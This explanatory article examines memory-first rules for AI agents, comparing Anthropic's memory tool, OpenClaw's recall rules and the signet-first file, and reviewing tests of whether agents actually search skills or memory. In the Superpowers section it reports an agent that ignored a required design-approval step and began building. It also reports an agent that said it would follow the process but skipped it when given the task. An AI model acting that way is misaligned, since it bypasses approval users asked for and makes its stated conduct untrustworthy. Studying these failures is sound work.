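# Memory-first protocols for AI agents and their effect on improvisation

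## Agents, persistent memory and improvisation

A memory-first protocol is a rule that an AI agent must search its stored notes, procedures or policies before it acts. Developers write such rules for agents that work over many sessions, such as those that edit a company's code or answer its customers. Without a record of earlier sessions, an agent has to rediscover or guess what someone has already worked out or decided. The rule may be part of the agent's written instructions, or software may enforce it. It governs one step in a longer process, and its value depends on the steps before and after it.

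### The agent loop and its limits

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model text, and the model replies with an action, often a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read a file or query a database. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses its next action. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

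The model itself retains nothing between calls. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), traces much of the need for memory to this statelessness, since an agent without a record of its earlier attempts tends to repeat their errors. Information can affect the next action only if it is in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Instructions, the user's request, earlier tool results and retrieved notes all share that space.

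Long sessions fill an agent's context window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a shorter summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a problem with repeated summaries called "summarization drift", in which each pass drops details that occur rarely, until only a generic version of the history remains. Du gives the example of an agent that has 50 user interactions a day and is told once, on the first day, never to call the production database directly. That instruction may survive the first summary and be gone by the third. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows why an important rule is easy to lose if somebody states it only once. A larger window delays the problem but adds another, because models recall material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. Du recommends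 keeping the raw records in an external store alongside the summaries.

### Persistent memory

Such a store is persistent memory, meaning records outside the model that survive the end of a session. It can be a plain text file, a database or a library of code. Du sorts what agents remember into four kinds, borrowed from the psychology of human memory. Working memory is what the context window currently holds. Episodic memory records particular events, semantic memory holds general facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. An agent that handles returned goods might draw on all four: the live conversation, a log of the customer's earlier requests, the policy on damaged items, and a script for issuing a replacement.

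Memory-first protocols rely most on policies and scripts. The term "stored procedure" covers both, because an agent consults either one to find out how someone has decided the task should be done.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides agent memory differently, into factual, experiential and working memory. It also argues that short-term and long-term memory need not be separate components, because one store can serve as both, depending on when the system writes to and reads from it.

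Du gives the relation between memory and action in one line:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

The subscript t numbers the steps of the loop. At step t the agent receives an input x_t, which may be a user's message or the result of the last tool call. M_t is the whole memory store at that step, and R is the search, which takes the store and the input and returns some records. The agent's current goals are g_t. The policy π, in practice the language model together with its prompt, turns the input, the retrieved records and the goals into the action a_t. A second equation in Du's survey describes how the store changes after each action. Because the agent's actions determine what it records, and those records shape its later actions, one bad entry can mislead it for many steps.

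Luo and colleagues stress the difference between the store and what a search returns from it at one step. A correct command in M_t affects the action only if R returns it. Retrieval is optional in Hu and colleagues' version of the loop, and some systems search only once, when the task begins, and pass the model an empty result at every later step. A memory-first protocol requires R to run before certain actions, but it does not determine what R returns or how π uses the result.

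Systems also differ in who decides when to search memory. Du distinguishes fixed rules written by a developer, memory tools that the model calls at its own discretion, and policies that the model learns through training. A memory-first rule in a prompt tells the model when to search but still relies on the model to call the search tool. Software enforcement takes that decision away from the model. Automatic loading removes the need for a decision because software places stored text directly in the context window.

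### Improvisation

An agent improvises when it chooses an action without relying on an applicable stored record. This can happen in three ways. The agent may not search its memory, it may search and find nothing (because no record was stored or the search missed it), or it may find a record and disregard it. The three cases look alike from outside but need different fixes. For example, a stricter rule about searching can fix the first case but does not help when the memory is empty.

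Improvisation covers a wide range of conduct. An agent improvises when it types the first command that seems likely, but also when it searches, finds nothing, and infers the command with some care from the project's configuration files. The second approach is much safer, even though neither is based on a record.

Improvisation is sometimes the right choice. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign, because the wording of a wrong record can still match the task, so a search for similar text keeps returning it. Du warns that stale recall can be worse than none. Human organizations have a similar problem. The laboratory study *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* describes routines as a major source of speed and reliability that can also hamper performance when people automatically carry them over into situations they do not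 fit. An agent that sees such a mismatch is right to depart from the record, and following the record would be an error even though it involves no improvisation.

### One command, guessed or looked up

A small case shows the difference in practice. Ostico, in *signet-first*, a published instruction file that sets out a memory-first protocol for coding agents, gives this as an example of a procedural record:

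`vendor/bin/phpunit --exclude-group=ExternalServices --no-coverage`

PHPUnit runs automated tests on PHP programs. The first option skips every test labelled ExternalServices. The second turns off the coverage report, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a small bug in a PHP project and check that nothing else has broken. It sees that PHPUnit is installed and runs `vendor/bin/phpunit`. That is a sensible guess and would be right in many projects, but here it also runs tests that, judging by their label, contact services outside the project. Those tests fail if the machine lacks the necessary passwords, and the agent may blame its own edit and start changing code that was correct. If the machine has the passwords, the result could be worse, because the tests might send real requests to a live service.

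The second agent searches the project's memory for the test procedure, finds the record and runs the command as written. The test result applies to the code the agent changed. The search adds one step.

An agent that guesses the command without consulting memory can still succeed. The project's configuration file might already exclude the external tests, in which case both agents get the same clean result. Or the guessing agent might read the failure messages, work out what the failing tests have in common and add the missing option itself. Passing tests alone don't show which agent consulted memory. The log of tool calls will show whether an agent searched memory, but even a search followed by the right command is weak evidence that the record led to that command, since the model might have chosen it anyway. A stronger test is to remove or alter the record, run the agent again and see whether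 its action changes.

Looking up a stored option can also fail. If someone has since renamed the group, the option no longer excludes the intended tests, and the second agent gets the same result as the first, but with more confidence in its command. Another of Ostico's sample records notes that the project uses PHPUnit 12.4, which is useful but will soon be out of date.

### Four conditions

The protocol works in a case like this only if the agent searches, the search returns the record written for this task, and the agent acts on it. The record must also be correct and apply to the situation.

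The losses compound. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and each assumes that the conditions above it have held.

| Condition | Invented probability | Share of tasks still on course |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The right record comes back | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The agent acts on it | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| The record is correct and applies | 0.9 | 0.45 |

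The product, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, is about 0.45, though no single figure looks alarming. Out of 100 tasks, the agent skips the search in 10. In 18 more, the search fails to return the right record, and in about 22 the agent has the record in its context window but doesn't follow it. In the remaining 5 or so failures, the agent follows a record that is wrong.

The same arithmetic shows how much a repair would help. Software that forces a search every time raises the first figure to 1, but the product only to about 0.50. Raising the third figure from 0.7 to 0.9, so that the agent more often acts on what it finds, brings the product to about 0.58. With other numbers the order could reverse, so choosing what to fix requires knowing where the agent fails.

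The 0.45 figure is not a success rate, because many of the tasks that drop out will still end well, as the lucky guess in the PHPUnit case did. Memory's net benefit is the number of failures it turns into successes (its gain) minus the number of successes it turns into failures (its regression). Nor can the four rates be multiplied to forecast the performance of any one system, since they come from separate experiments on different agents and tasks. Each probability is also conditional on the steps before it. For example, an agent may well search most reliably on easy tasks, where the record is also easiest to find.

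### Older roots

Case-based reasoning, an artificial intelligence method that solves a problem by first looking up how a similar one was solved, is much older than language models. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the classic account of it as a four-step cycle. The system retrieves a similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution based on how it performs, and retains the result as a new case. The cycle includes revision because the old case is only similar to the new one. Ostico's rule for commands is stricter, requiring the agent to use the stored version exactly. This works well for a test command, which is either right or wrong for a given project, but much less well for a debugging problem that only loosely resembles an earlier one.

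In management research, Moorman and Miner (1998) define improvisation in *Organizational improvisation and organizational memory* as the degree to which the composition and execution of an action converge in time. Their definition depends on timing, whereas the one for agents depends on the absence of a record. An agent that spends ten minutes deriving a command from configuration files and then runs it has hardly improvised in Moorman and Miner's sense. An agent that makes up its action on the spot meets both definitions.

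Moorman and Miner propose that memory for skills and memory for facts affect the results of improvisation differently. They also suggest that improvisation can add to an organization's memory by generating experiments. Similarly, if an AI agent guesses a command and it works, the command could be saved to the agent's memory.

In their companion study, *The Convergence of Planning and Execution*, Moorman and Miner (1998) followed two product development teams for nine months, one at a maker of electronic instruments and one at a food manufacturer. They sampled 107 actions from the teams' meetings. The team leaders rated each action within a week for how far the team had improvised and how much memory it had to draw on, then rated the short-term results about four weeks later. Teams tended to improvise less when they had more memory to draw on (correlation −0.60).

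But memory was also associated with better improvisation. More improvised actions tended to do worse on time efficiency where memory was low (a standardized coefficient of −0.18) and better where it was high (+0.17). Cost efficiency moved in the same direction, but the difference for success with customers was too small to count as a finding. Improvisation was also associated with poorer product design in calm conditions and better design in turbulent ones. If anything similar holds for agents, a full memory store is worth having even when the agent departs from it.

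The evidence is thin for such a general conclusion. Moorman and Miner note that studying only two firms limits how far the results generalize, and that the same people rated both the actions and their outcomes. They also measured memory by whether the team had well-defined procedures, a standard approach, knowledge and skills for the action, but did not measure whether anyone searched this memory before acting.

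## What existing protocols tell the agent to do

Three published protocols show how developers word a memory-first rule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes one with its memory tool. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its notes in plain text files, has another. The third is *signet-first*, the file by Ostico that was the source of the PHPUnit example. All three are prompt instructions that no software enforces. They differ in when the agent must search and how much they leave to its judgment afterwards.

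### Anthropic's memory tool

The memory tool gives Claude a directory, `/memories`, in which it can create, read, edit and delete files. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool*, Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out and returns the results. The developer turns on the tool by adding one entry to the list of tools sent with an API request. Anthropic's API then adds an instruction to the system prompt, the text Claude receives before the conversation.

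The instruction opens in capitals: "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE." The model should use the tool's `view` command to check for earlier progress, then record its status, progress and thoughts as it works on the task. The instruction ends with a warning that the context window might be reset at any moment, and that the model could lose whatever it has not written down.

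That warning shows that the instruction is mainly meant to let an agent resume its own interrupted work, rather than look up a procedure that someone else has settled. Developers can still put procedures in the directory, and Anthropic's worked example includes some.

In the example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude first calls `view` on `/memories`, and the application returns a list of two files with their sizes, `customer_service_guidelines.xml` and `refund_policies.xml`. Claude then opens the guidelines, which begin with instructions to address customers by their first name and use empathetic language. It tells the user it can help based on those guidelines and asks for the details of the ticket.

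So Claude consulted its memory before it knew what the ticket was about. It had to choose a file by name, because viewing a directory lists the files without searching their contents, and it reasonably chose the guidelines. But if the ticket turns out to concern a refund, Claude will need the refund policy, which it did not open, and the instruction does not require it to check memory again once the details arrive. A capable model may well do so anyway, using its own judgment.

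The rule has no exemptions, so an agent asked to correct one spelling mistake must still view the directory first. It also includes no instructions for what the agent should do if the directory is empty. Anthropic specifies only what the application should return in that case, which is the usual header and a single line for the directory itself, with no error message. This response shows that there are no notes, and how to proceed is left to the model.

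The instruction also does not cover a note that conflicts with what the agent can see. In the tool's description, Anthropic tells Claude to keep the directory organized, and in an optional extra prompt it asks Claude to keep the contents up to date. Anthropic also advises developers to delete files that have not been read for a long time. That will remove forgotten notes, but not a wrong note that the agent reads every day.

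For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a fuller routine. In the first session, the agent sets up a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any startup script. It reads these files at the start of every later session and updates the log at the end. It marks a feature complete only after testing it from end to end, so that the next session doesn't rely on a false record. This is advice to developers, and the API does not add it to the prompt.

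### OpenClaw's recall rules

OpenClaw requires the agent to search its notes only for questions on certain subjects. The software loads the agent's curated long-term notes from `MEMORY.md` at the start of each session. The agent's daily notes are in separate dated files, and it has to search for most of them.

Every tool comes with a description that the model reads when it decides which tool to call. In source code from April 2026, OpenClaw (2026) describes its search tool as a "Mandatory recall step". The agent must run it before answering questions about prior work, decisions, dates, people, preferences or todos, and should tell the user if memory is unavailable. *OpenClaw Memory System Research* (2026), an independent reading of the code dated 24 March, quotes the same list, which confirms that the wording was in use that spring.

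The system prompt in OpenClaw (2026) repeated the rule under the heading "Memory Recall" and added two steps. After searching, the agent should read only the lines it needs, and if its confidence is still low, it should say that it checked. The software adjusts these instructions to the tools available. For example, an agent that can search but cannot open individual notes is told to answer from the search results, and an agent with neither tool receives no memory instruction.

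This wording covers questions about the past better than it covers actions. "What did we decide about the test suite?" clearly requires a search. "Run the tests" is not a question and mentions none of the six subjects, although a careful model could treat the test command as prior work or as a decision.

*OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by OpenClaw maintainer VelvetShark, fills that gap. It recommends adding a "Retrieval Protocol" to `AGENTS.md`, a file of working rules that OpenClaw also loads automatically. Before any non-trivial work, the agent searches for the project, topic or user preference, reads the relevant part of a file if needed, then starts the task. The guide does not define "non-trivial", so the agent decides which tasks the rule covers.

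Because VelvetShark's rule is in `AGENTS.md`, it also reaches sub-agents, which run separately when the main agent hands them part of a job. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, sub-agents get a shorter prompt that leaves out the built-in Memory Recall section but includes `AGENTS.md`. A sub-agent that has the search tool would still see the tool's description.

OpenClaw's current documentation is less strict than the word "mandatory" suggests. Under its *Memory overview*, the agent can answer directly when the conversation, the files loaded at the start or any automatically recalled notes fully answer the question. It searches when that context is missing or answers only part of the question, and it must still disclose recall that is partial, stale or unavailable. This avoids pointless searches, but the model has to judge whether its context is complete, which can be difficult from that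 context alone. Suppose `MEMORY.md` names a deployment server and last week's daily note records a move to a new one. The loaded file appears to fully answer a question about which server to use, and nothing in it would prompt the agent to search.

The rules are still changing. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* list one fix that keeps the memory guidance consistent with the sources a user has configured and another that warns the agent when search results may be stale.

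OpenClaw has also moved some of the searching out of the main agent. The reason, according to one version of its *Active memory*, is that most memory systems are reactive, because the main agent has to decide to search. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a first stage that needs no model. Software compares each incoming message with short trigger phrases attached to curated notes and places up to three strong matches in the context window. In eligible conversations, a separate recall agent can then run as a second stage. According to the current version of *Active memory*, the default is to run this agent only if the message asks about the past and the first stage found no strong match.

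According to OpenClaw's *How it works*, the recall agent returns "NONE" if it finds only a weak connection, and the main agent replies without extra context. OpenClaw also makes it a design principle that a broken memory system should not stop a reply, so every memory step before the reply has a time limit, a fallback or both. This is easy to defend for a chat assistant, since a user would usually prefer an answer without memory to no answer, but it would be harder to defend letting an agent proceed without memory when it is about to run a deployment or a bulk deletion.

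OpenClaw has no single rule for a conflict between memory and the present situation. Newer notes can replace older ones on the same subject, and the system prompt tells the agent to check changeable facts live. OpenClaw also advises that notes affecting later actions include the condition under which they apply, when they expire, what the agent should avoid and, where it matters, who the source is. One sample note says that another session is designing a migration, and that the agent should not edit the code from this conversation until the plan is ready.

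Before compaction, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn that reminds the agent to save important context. This reminder is on by default, but compaction goes ahead even if the agent saves nothing. Under VelvetShark's guide, the agent should also write down anything important as soon as it learns it, turn each correction into a rule in `MEMORY.md`, and summarize the session when it ends or grows long.

### The signet-first file

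Ostico's *signet-first* is the most detailed of the three and the only one labelled a "Memory-First Protocol". It is one developer's file, and there is little record of its use. Its listing in the SkillsCat registry shows only an unlabelled "1" beside the developer's name. The file is worth reading for the cases it is meant to settle, but it is not evidence of common practice.

The name comes from Signet, a memory system the agent uses where it is installed. Elsewhere, the agent uses whatever memory its platform provides. If the agent has no memory it can write to, only the two rules on searching apply, and it searches the project's files instead.

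There are eight rules, and several have a list of exceptions called skip clauses. Ostico states that these lists are exhaustive, so an agent may not invent an exception because a case seems special.

Under the first rule, the agent must search for the verified procedure before it runs any build, test, lint (automatic error and style checking) or deploy command, or any other project-specific command. It may skip the search if the user has typed the exact command in the current message. The rule also exempts single-line edits that run no command, but this exception has no effect because the rule only covers commands.

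Another rule requires the agent to search for recent summaries and unfinished work at the start of a session. The agent may skip this if the user immediately gives it a self-contained task, such as fixing a typo on a numbered line of a named file. If the user asks it to carry on with earlier work, the agent searches only the daily logs.

Ostico also sets out how to search. The agent runs a query and judges whether the content of the results answers its question, regardless of their relevance scores. If it does, the agent uses the answer and stops. If not, it may refine the query up to twice, by filtering for a type of record or using more specific keywords. If all three searches fail, it turns to the project's files. Ostico separately forbids repeating a query with minor variations, so each refinement must be substantial.

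When a memory search returns nothing relevant, the agent must tell the user so in one sentence that includes the query, and say that it is checking the project files. This notice lets the user tell an empty search from no search at all. The agent may omit it if the search was "speculative", meaning that the agent expected no results and already had a fallback plan. Only the agent can say what it expected, so it could use this exception to omit many notices.

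When memory conflicts with the current code, Ostico's rule is to trust the code, because a record only captures what someone understood when they stored it. The agent should then update or remove the stale record. If the record describes a decision or the reasons for one, the agent must raise the conflict with the user before changing the record, because the code may have departed from the decision by accident.

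This rule can work only if the agent sees both the record and the code. In the example of the renamed PHPUnit group, the agent stops searching once it finds the stored command, so it has no reason to open the test files, where it would see the new name.

An agent could also make the opposite mistake. It might read PHPUnit's configuration file, find nothing that excludes the external tests, and conclude that the code contradicts the stored command. The command is filed as a procedure, so the protection for decisions does not cover it. An agent that applied the rule literally could delete the only record that those tests should be skipped.

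Three of the remaining rules deal with writing to memory. The agent stores a conclusion after any multi-step investigation, searches for duplicates before storing anything, and writes a summary at the end of a substantial session.

### The three compared

| | Anthropic | OpenClaw | Ostico |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the search | The start of any work | A question about prior work, decisions, dates, people, preferences or todos; with VelvetShark's addition, any non-trivial work | The start of a session; any project command; any attempt to store a record |
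| What is exempt | Nothing | Other subjects; under the current wording, any question the context already answers fully | Self-contained tasks at the start of a session; commands the user has typed out |
| What happens when nothing is found | No instruction | The agent says that it checked, or that memory is unavailable, and may still answer | Up to two refined searches, then the project files, with a notice to the user |
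| What happens on conflict | No instruction | No single rule; the agent checks changeable facts live, and newer notes can replace older ones | The code wins; the agent consults the user before changing a recorded decision or reason |
| What the agent must write back | Status, progress and thoughts | Important context before compaction; with VelvetShark's addition, lessons, corrections and summaries | Conclusions, session summaries and answers found in files after an empty search |

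### Where the rules permit improvisation

Anthropic's instruction is the strictest about viewing the memory directory but the loosest about what the agent does next. It requires the agent to view the directory but not to follow what is there, so an agent that lists the directory, opens no file and guesses has arguably complied. The only improvisation it clearly rules out is acting before the first view.

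OpenClaw is more permissive, letting the agent answer without searching if the subject is outside the list or if the agent already seems to have enough context. If a search turns up little, the agent may still answer, but it must say how little it found. A user who reads "I checked and found nothing certain" can treat the answer as a guess. This disclosure protects chat assistant users reasonably well, but it does less for someone whose agent is working unattended, because the agent may act before they read it.

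Ostico is the only one of the three protocols that says how the agent should improvise. After an empty search, the agent must check the project's files rather than type the first command that seems likely. An agent can infer a test command from a configuration file with some confidence, but the project may not record anywhere which customers must not receive a replacement. Ostico does not say what to do when the files have no answer either, and none of the three protocols tells the agent to stop and ask a person in that situation.

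Ostico's next step requires the agent to store any answer it finds in the files, so that the gaps in memory fill over time. The first rule mentions a "verified procedure", but none of the rules define verification or require the agent to run a command successfully before saving it. The agent could therefore save a plausible inference in one session and use it exactly as stored in the next, as if it were an established procedure. The revision step in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle guards against this, and Anthropic's advice to test a feature before marking it complete does the same for progress logs.

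In the PHPUnit task, what an agent must do when told only to "run the tests" depends on the protocol's wording. Under Ostico's rule, the agent must search for the command. Under Anthropic's, it must look at its directory, but it will notice the command only if a file name suggests it or the agent happens to open the right file. OpenClaw's list of subjects doesn't make clear whether the agent must check its memory, and VelvetShark's addition settles this only if the agent considers running tests non-trivial.

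### What the authors claim and what they have tested

VelvetShark makes the plainest claim for such a rule: "Without this, the agent guesses. With it, the agent checks its notes first." The guide draws on public documentation, reported issues and more than two months of daily use, and a maintainer is well placed to notice when an agent fails to search. But VelvetShark reports no comparison of the same tasks with and without the rule, and no count of how often the agent obeyed it. The guide also warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and recommends permission gates and tool restrictions where safety matters.

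Anthropic states that Claude automatically checks its memory directory before starting a task. The customer service exchange illustrates this intended behavior, but Anthropic's page doesn't report how often Claude follows it. Ostico provides instructions but no results. OpenClaw's documentation explains that a stored note can record that an action needs approval, but it directs users to approval settings and sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach, to enforce such restrictions.

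None of these documents reports a controlled test. Such a test would run the same model on the same tasks with the same store of records, include the rule in half the runs, and count searches and successful outcomes separately.

*openclaw memory core plus*, written by the developer of an OpenClaw plugin, reports that the model does not always carry out the "mandatory recall step", even when the relevant record is in the database. The developer built the plugin to solve this problem and gives no figures, so the report is an anecdote from an interested party. It is still plausible, because the description is only one more piece of text in the model's context.

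## Whether agents search when told to

None of the three protocols comes with data on how often agents follow it. The closest data come from tests of skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent can load on demand. Skills raise much the same problem as a memory store, because the agent sees only a name and a short description and has to load the rest before it can use the contents. When agents in these tests were left to decide for themselves, they often loaded nothing. Agents told to look for skills loaded them more often, in nearly every case in one test and in about a third of cases in another.

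### Vercel's test on Next.js 16

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) reports a test on Next.js, Vercel's web framework. Version 16 introduced features too new to be in the models' training data, such as the `forbidden()` function and the `'use cache'` directive. An agent that relied on its training would tend to write outdated code, so the agents had good reason to look things up.

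Vercel compared four configurations. The first gave the agent no documentation. The second added the Next.js documentation as a skill the agent could load or ignore. The third kept the skill and used `AGENTS.md`, the automatically loaded file of working rules, to instruct the agent to explore the project structure and then invoke the skill before writing code. The fourth put an index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md`.

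| Configuration | Pass rate | Build | Lint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Optional skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill with an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index always in context | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the skill was optional, agents never invoked it in 56% of cases. Telling them to use it raised use above 95% and the pass rate to 79%. Since agents rarely skipped the search once instructed, most of the remaining failures must have had another cause.

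When the skill was optional, agents loaded the documentation in 44% of cases, but the overall pass rate did not improve. It should have risen by about 12 points if loading the documentation had helped as much as it did under the instruction. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, citing a drop in tests passed from 63% to 58%.

Vercel does not state how many tasks it used, but 19 is the smallest number that fits every percentage in the table. If the suite had 19 tasks, both puzzles are small, since the drop in tests passed is one task and the missing 12 points are about two. The gap between 79% and 100% is four tasks. If the two configurations were equally good and chance decided which of them failed each of those four, the same configuration would fail all four one time in eight. For the nine tasks that separate the index from no documentation, the same calculation gives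 one in 256. The test is therefore fairly clear evidence that documentation helps, but much weaker evidence that an index beats an instruction the agent obeys.

The 56% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 19. It could be 32 of 57 runs, if agents attempted each task three times. It might also come from an earlier version of the suite, since Vercel gives the figure before describing how it rewrote tests that were ambiguous or leaked their answers.

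Vercel does not name the model either. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* reproduces the results chart, which labels the winning column "Claude.md". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses that file name for its working rules, so it was probably the agent under test. Vercel also has an interest in the result, because its post ends with a command that installs the index in a Next.js project. But it had expected skills to win and reported that they lost.

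### What the index left to the agent

Vercel attributes the 100% result mainly to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up, because the information was already present. This is only partly true, because the agent still had to choose a documentation file from a local folder and open it. The information already present was an 8-kilobyte index of file names and folder paths, which Vercel had compressed from about 40 kilobytes. The index also included an instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning" on any Next.js task.

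The winning configuration combined an instruction to search with a list of what the search could find. Vercel doesn't report how often agents opened the files, and didn't test the index without the instruction. If anything, the result suggests that agents retrieve well when they can see what is there. It doesn't show that retrieval is unnecessary.

A memory store could have the same kind of index. In the PHPUnit case, with one loaded line listing `testing.md` as the location of the verified test command, the agent would know that a record exists and where to find it. It could look up the command without first suspecting that the project had an unusual test procedure.

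### Searching first or exploring first

Vercel also found that the wording of the instruction changed what agents did after they obeyed it. With "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, built its solution around the patterns it found there and missed what the project required. "Explore project first, then invoke skill" gave better results: the agent learned about the project, then used the documentation as a reference.

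In Vercel's one example, the `'use cache'` task, an agent that began by invoking the skill wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file, while an agent that began by exploring made both changes. Vercel gives no pass rates for the two wordings, and a single task can't show how large the effect is.

Still, this is direct evidence on the order of search and exploration, and it conflicts with some widely used instructions. Superpowers, a collection of skills for coding agents by the developer Jesse Vincent, requires the agent to invoke any relevant skill before it responds or acts, according to its listing in Tessl's *using-superpowers*. The agent must do this even before exploring the code or asking the user to clarify. Anthropic's rule that Claude view its memory directory before anything else sets the same order.

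Exploring the project first would plausibly help an agent search. An agent that searches immediately has only the user's request to work from. After reading the project, it knows which version is installed and which files the change will touch, so it can search for something more specific and judge whether the results fit.

The finding may not carry over fully to memory. Vercel's skill held general documentation about the framework, whereas a record that says "skip the external tests here" is a fact about the project, so an agent that reads it early is learning context. Exploring can also do harm if it includes running commands. The better wording still required the agent to consult the documentation before it wrote any code. A memory-first rule can likewise require the agent to check memory before it takes the risky action, while letting it read files beforehand, which Ostico's rule on project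 commands already allows.

### When the agent must judge what is relevant

A near copy of Vercel's instruction worked far less well in another test. *Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong*, by the software consultancy Codeminer42, reports five scripted conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, each three or four turns long. In one, the user asks for a function that validates email addresses, then for support for international addresses, a bug fix, and finally a restructuring of the code. The skills described ways of working, such as writing tests before code or finding the root cause of a bug before fixing it.

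With the skills installed but no instruction to use them, the agent invoked a skill in 1 of 15 turns. A line telling it to explore the project and then invoke "the relevant skill for the task at hand" raised this to 5 turns. The full Superpowers plugin, which loads a much more forceful rule at the start of each session, raised it to 10. Codeminer42's detailed tables list 17 turns for each configuration, which would make the last two rates 29% and 59% instead of the published 33% and 66%.

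The agent did not need to load a skill on every turn. One request was only to explain a file, and a skill loaded on one turn was still in the context window on the next. Even so, 33% is far below Vercel's 95%. The most likely reason is that Vercel's instruction named the skill and every task concerned Next.js, so the agent did not have to decide whether a skill was relevant, or which one. Codeminer42's instruction left that decision to the agent. This explanation is a guess, because the two tests also differed in their tasks and possibly their models. If it is right, agents should follow VelvetShark's rule for "non-trivial" work less often than Ostico's list of commands.

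Competing text in the context window also seems to matter. In an earlier run, Codeminer42 had left other plugins and skills on the machine, and all the rates were lower: 41% with Superpowers, 6% with the one-line instruction and 0% without it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) measured this effect on 86 tasks by adding irrelevant skills to the useful ones and letting the agents choose.

| Irrelevant skills added | Runs that loaded no skill | Share of needed skills loaded |
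|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 27.9% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.8% | 27.6% |

As the list grew, the agents mostly stopped loading skills at all. They rarely loaded a wrong skill in place of the right one. The same problem could affect any memory store that shows the agent a list of file names, as Anthropic's does. It may be smaller in a store with a search tool, since the agent never sees the whole list, but the agent then has to decide to search without any reminder of what is there.

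The more procedures a job needs, the more likely an agent is to miss at least one search. *Skill Roulette* (2026) calculates that if an agent invokes each of four skills with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, and never recovers from a miss, it invokes all four only about 13% of the time.

### Vincent's tests of a skills-first rule

Developers often suspect that agents told to search first will drop the rule under pressure, as people do. *Testing CLAUDE.md Skills Documentation* (2026), a surviving copy of the Superpowers project's plan for testing this, describes four scenarios. In one, a production system is down at a cost of $5,000 a minute, and the agent can start debugging at once and finish in about five minutes, or spend two minutes checking its skills first. In the other three, the agent has already spent 45 minutes on a working solution, has a user who wants a quick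 fix, or has done the same kind of task many times.

The plan calls for running each scenario with five versions of the agent's instructions. One does not mention skills, one suggests the agent "consider checking" for them, and the strongest warns the agent that it has failed if it ignored an applicable skill. The plan predicts that the mild suggestion will fail under pressure and that the strongest version will get strong compliance, but it reports no results. *Superpowers 4* (2025), a release announcement on Vincent's site, mentions some basic end-to-end tests of skill use but says they are "not a proper evals suite".

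Vincent later identified a weakness in the scenarios. Each one gives the agent a choice between A and B, and one option is to check the skills, which reminds the agent of the rule when it might have forgotten it. In a later round of testing, which Vincent had Claude Opus 4.6 write up, the model proposed asking an agent what it would do first. Vincent objected that this differs from watching what it does. *Superpowers v4.3.0* (Claude, 2026) reports that the agent answered correctly every time it was asked, but skipped to building when given the task.

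In that round, Vincent and Claude gave the same request for a to-do list app to agents with different versions of the skills and logged every tool call. The agent with the original version invoked the right skill, which required it to propose a design and get the user's approval, but then ignored that process and tried to set up the project. A test that counted only invocations would have scored this as a success.

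They rewrote the skill with a checklist, a process diagram and a block of text labelled a hard gate, which forbids writing code before the user approves a design. Despite its label, the gate is only a prompt, and no software enforces it. After this change, the agent followed the process and stopped for approval.

Claude credits the stricter wording, but it also fixed a bug in the same release, so the improvement could have come from the wording, the fix or both. Superpowers loads its main rule, which tells the agent to use skills, through a hook, a script that runs automatically at the start of a session. The hook had been running in the background to avoid delaying the first turn, and in that mode its text never reached the model. The logs showed no error. Vincent had therefore been comparing different wordings while the main rule was missing from the agent's context window. The post also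 describes only one successful run.

The same fault could affect any memory-first protocol. A developer needs to check that a rule is in the text the model receives before concluding that the agent disobeys it.

### Searching on the agent's behalf

When information loads automatically, the agent doesn't have to follow an instruction to search for it. The simplest method is to load a whole file every time, which Codeminer42 tried by writing its working methods directly into `CLAUDE.md`. Codeminer42 checked on four turns whether the agent wrote tests before code. The agent did so on all four with this method and with Superpowers, on three with the one-line instruction, and on one with the skills alone.

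Loading a whole file is practical only while the notes are short. OpenClaw's *Auto-Recall* documents a plugin that loads only what seems relevant. Before the model sees a user's message, the plugin uses it as a search query. It searches the same index of notes as the agent's own search tool and keeps up to five results that score at least 0.5 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts 0.15 from the scores of raw logs from earlier sessions so that curated notes tend to rank above them. The plugin places the results ahead of the user's message, up to an estimated 768 tokens (a few hundred words), and marks them so that the model can tell them from what the user wrote. The search takes about a tenth of a second because, unlike OpenClaw's built-in recall agent, it doesn't call a second model.

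The plugin always attempts a search when the user sends a message it does not skip, but it does not search between messages. If the user asks the agent to fix a login bug, the plugin looks for notes about login bugs. When the agent decides to run the tests twenty steps later, the plugin does not search again, because no new message has arrived. The record with the correct PHPUnit command will be in the context window only if it matched the original request. Ostico's rule would trigger a search when the agent decided to run the tests, if the agent obeyed it.

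The plugin also skips messages shorter than 10 characters, on the assumption that they rarely benefit from a search. "Run tests" has nine.

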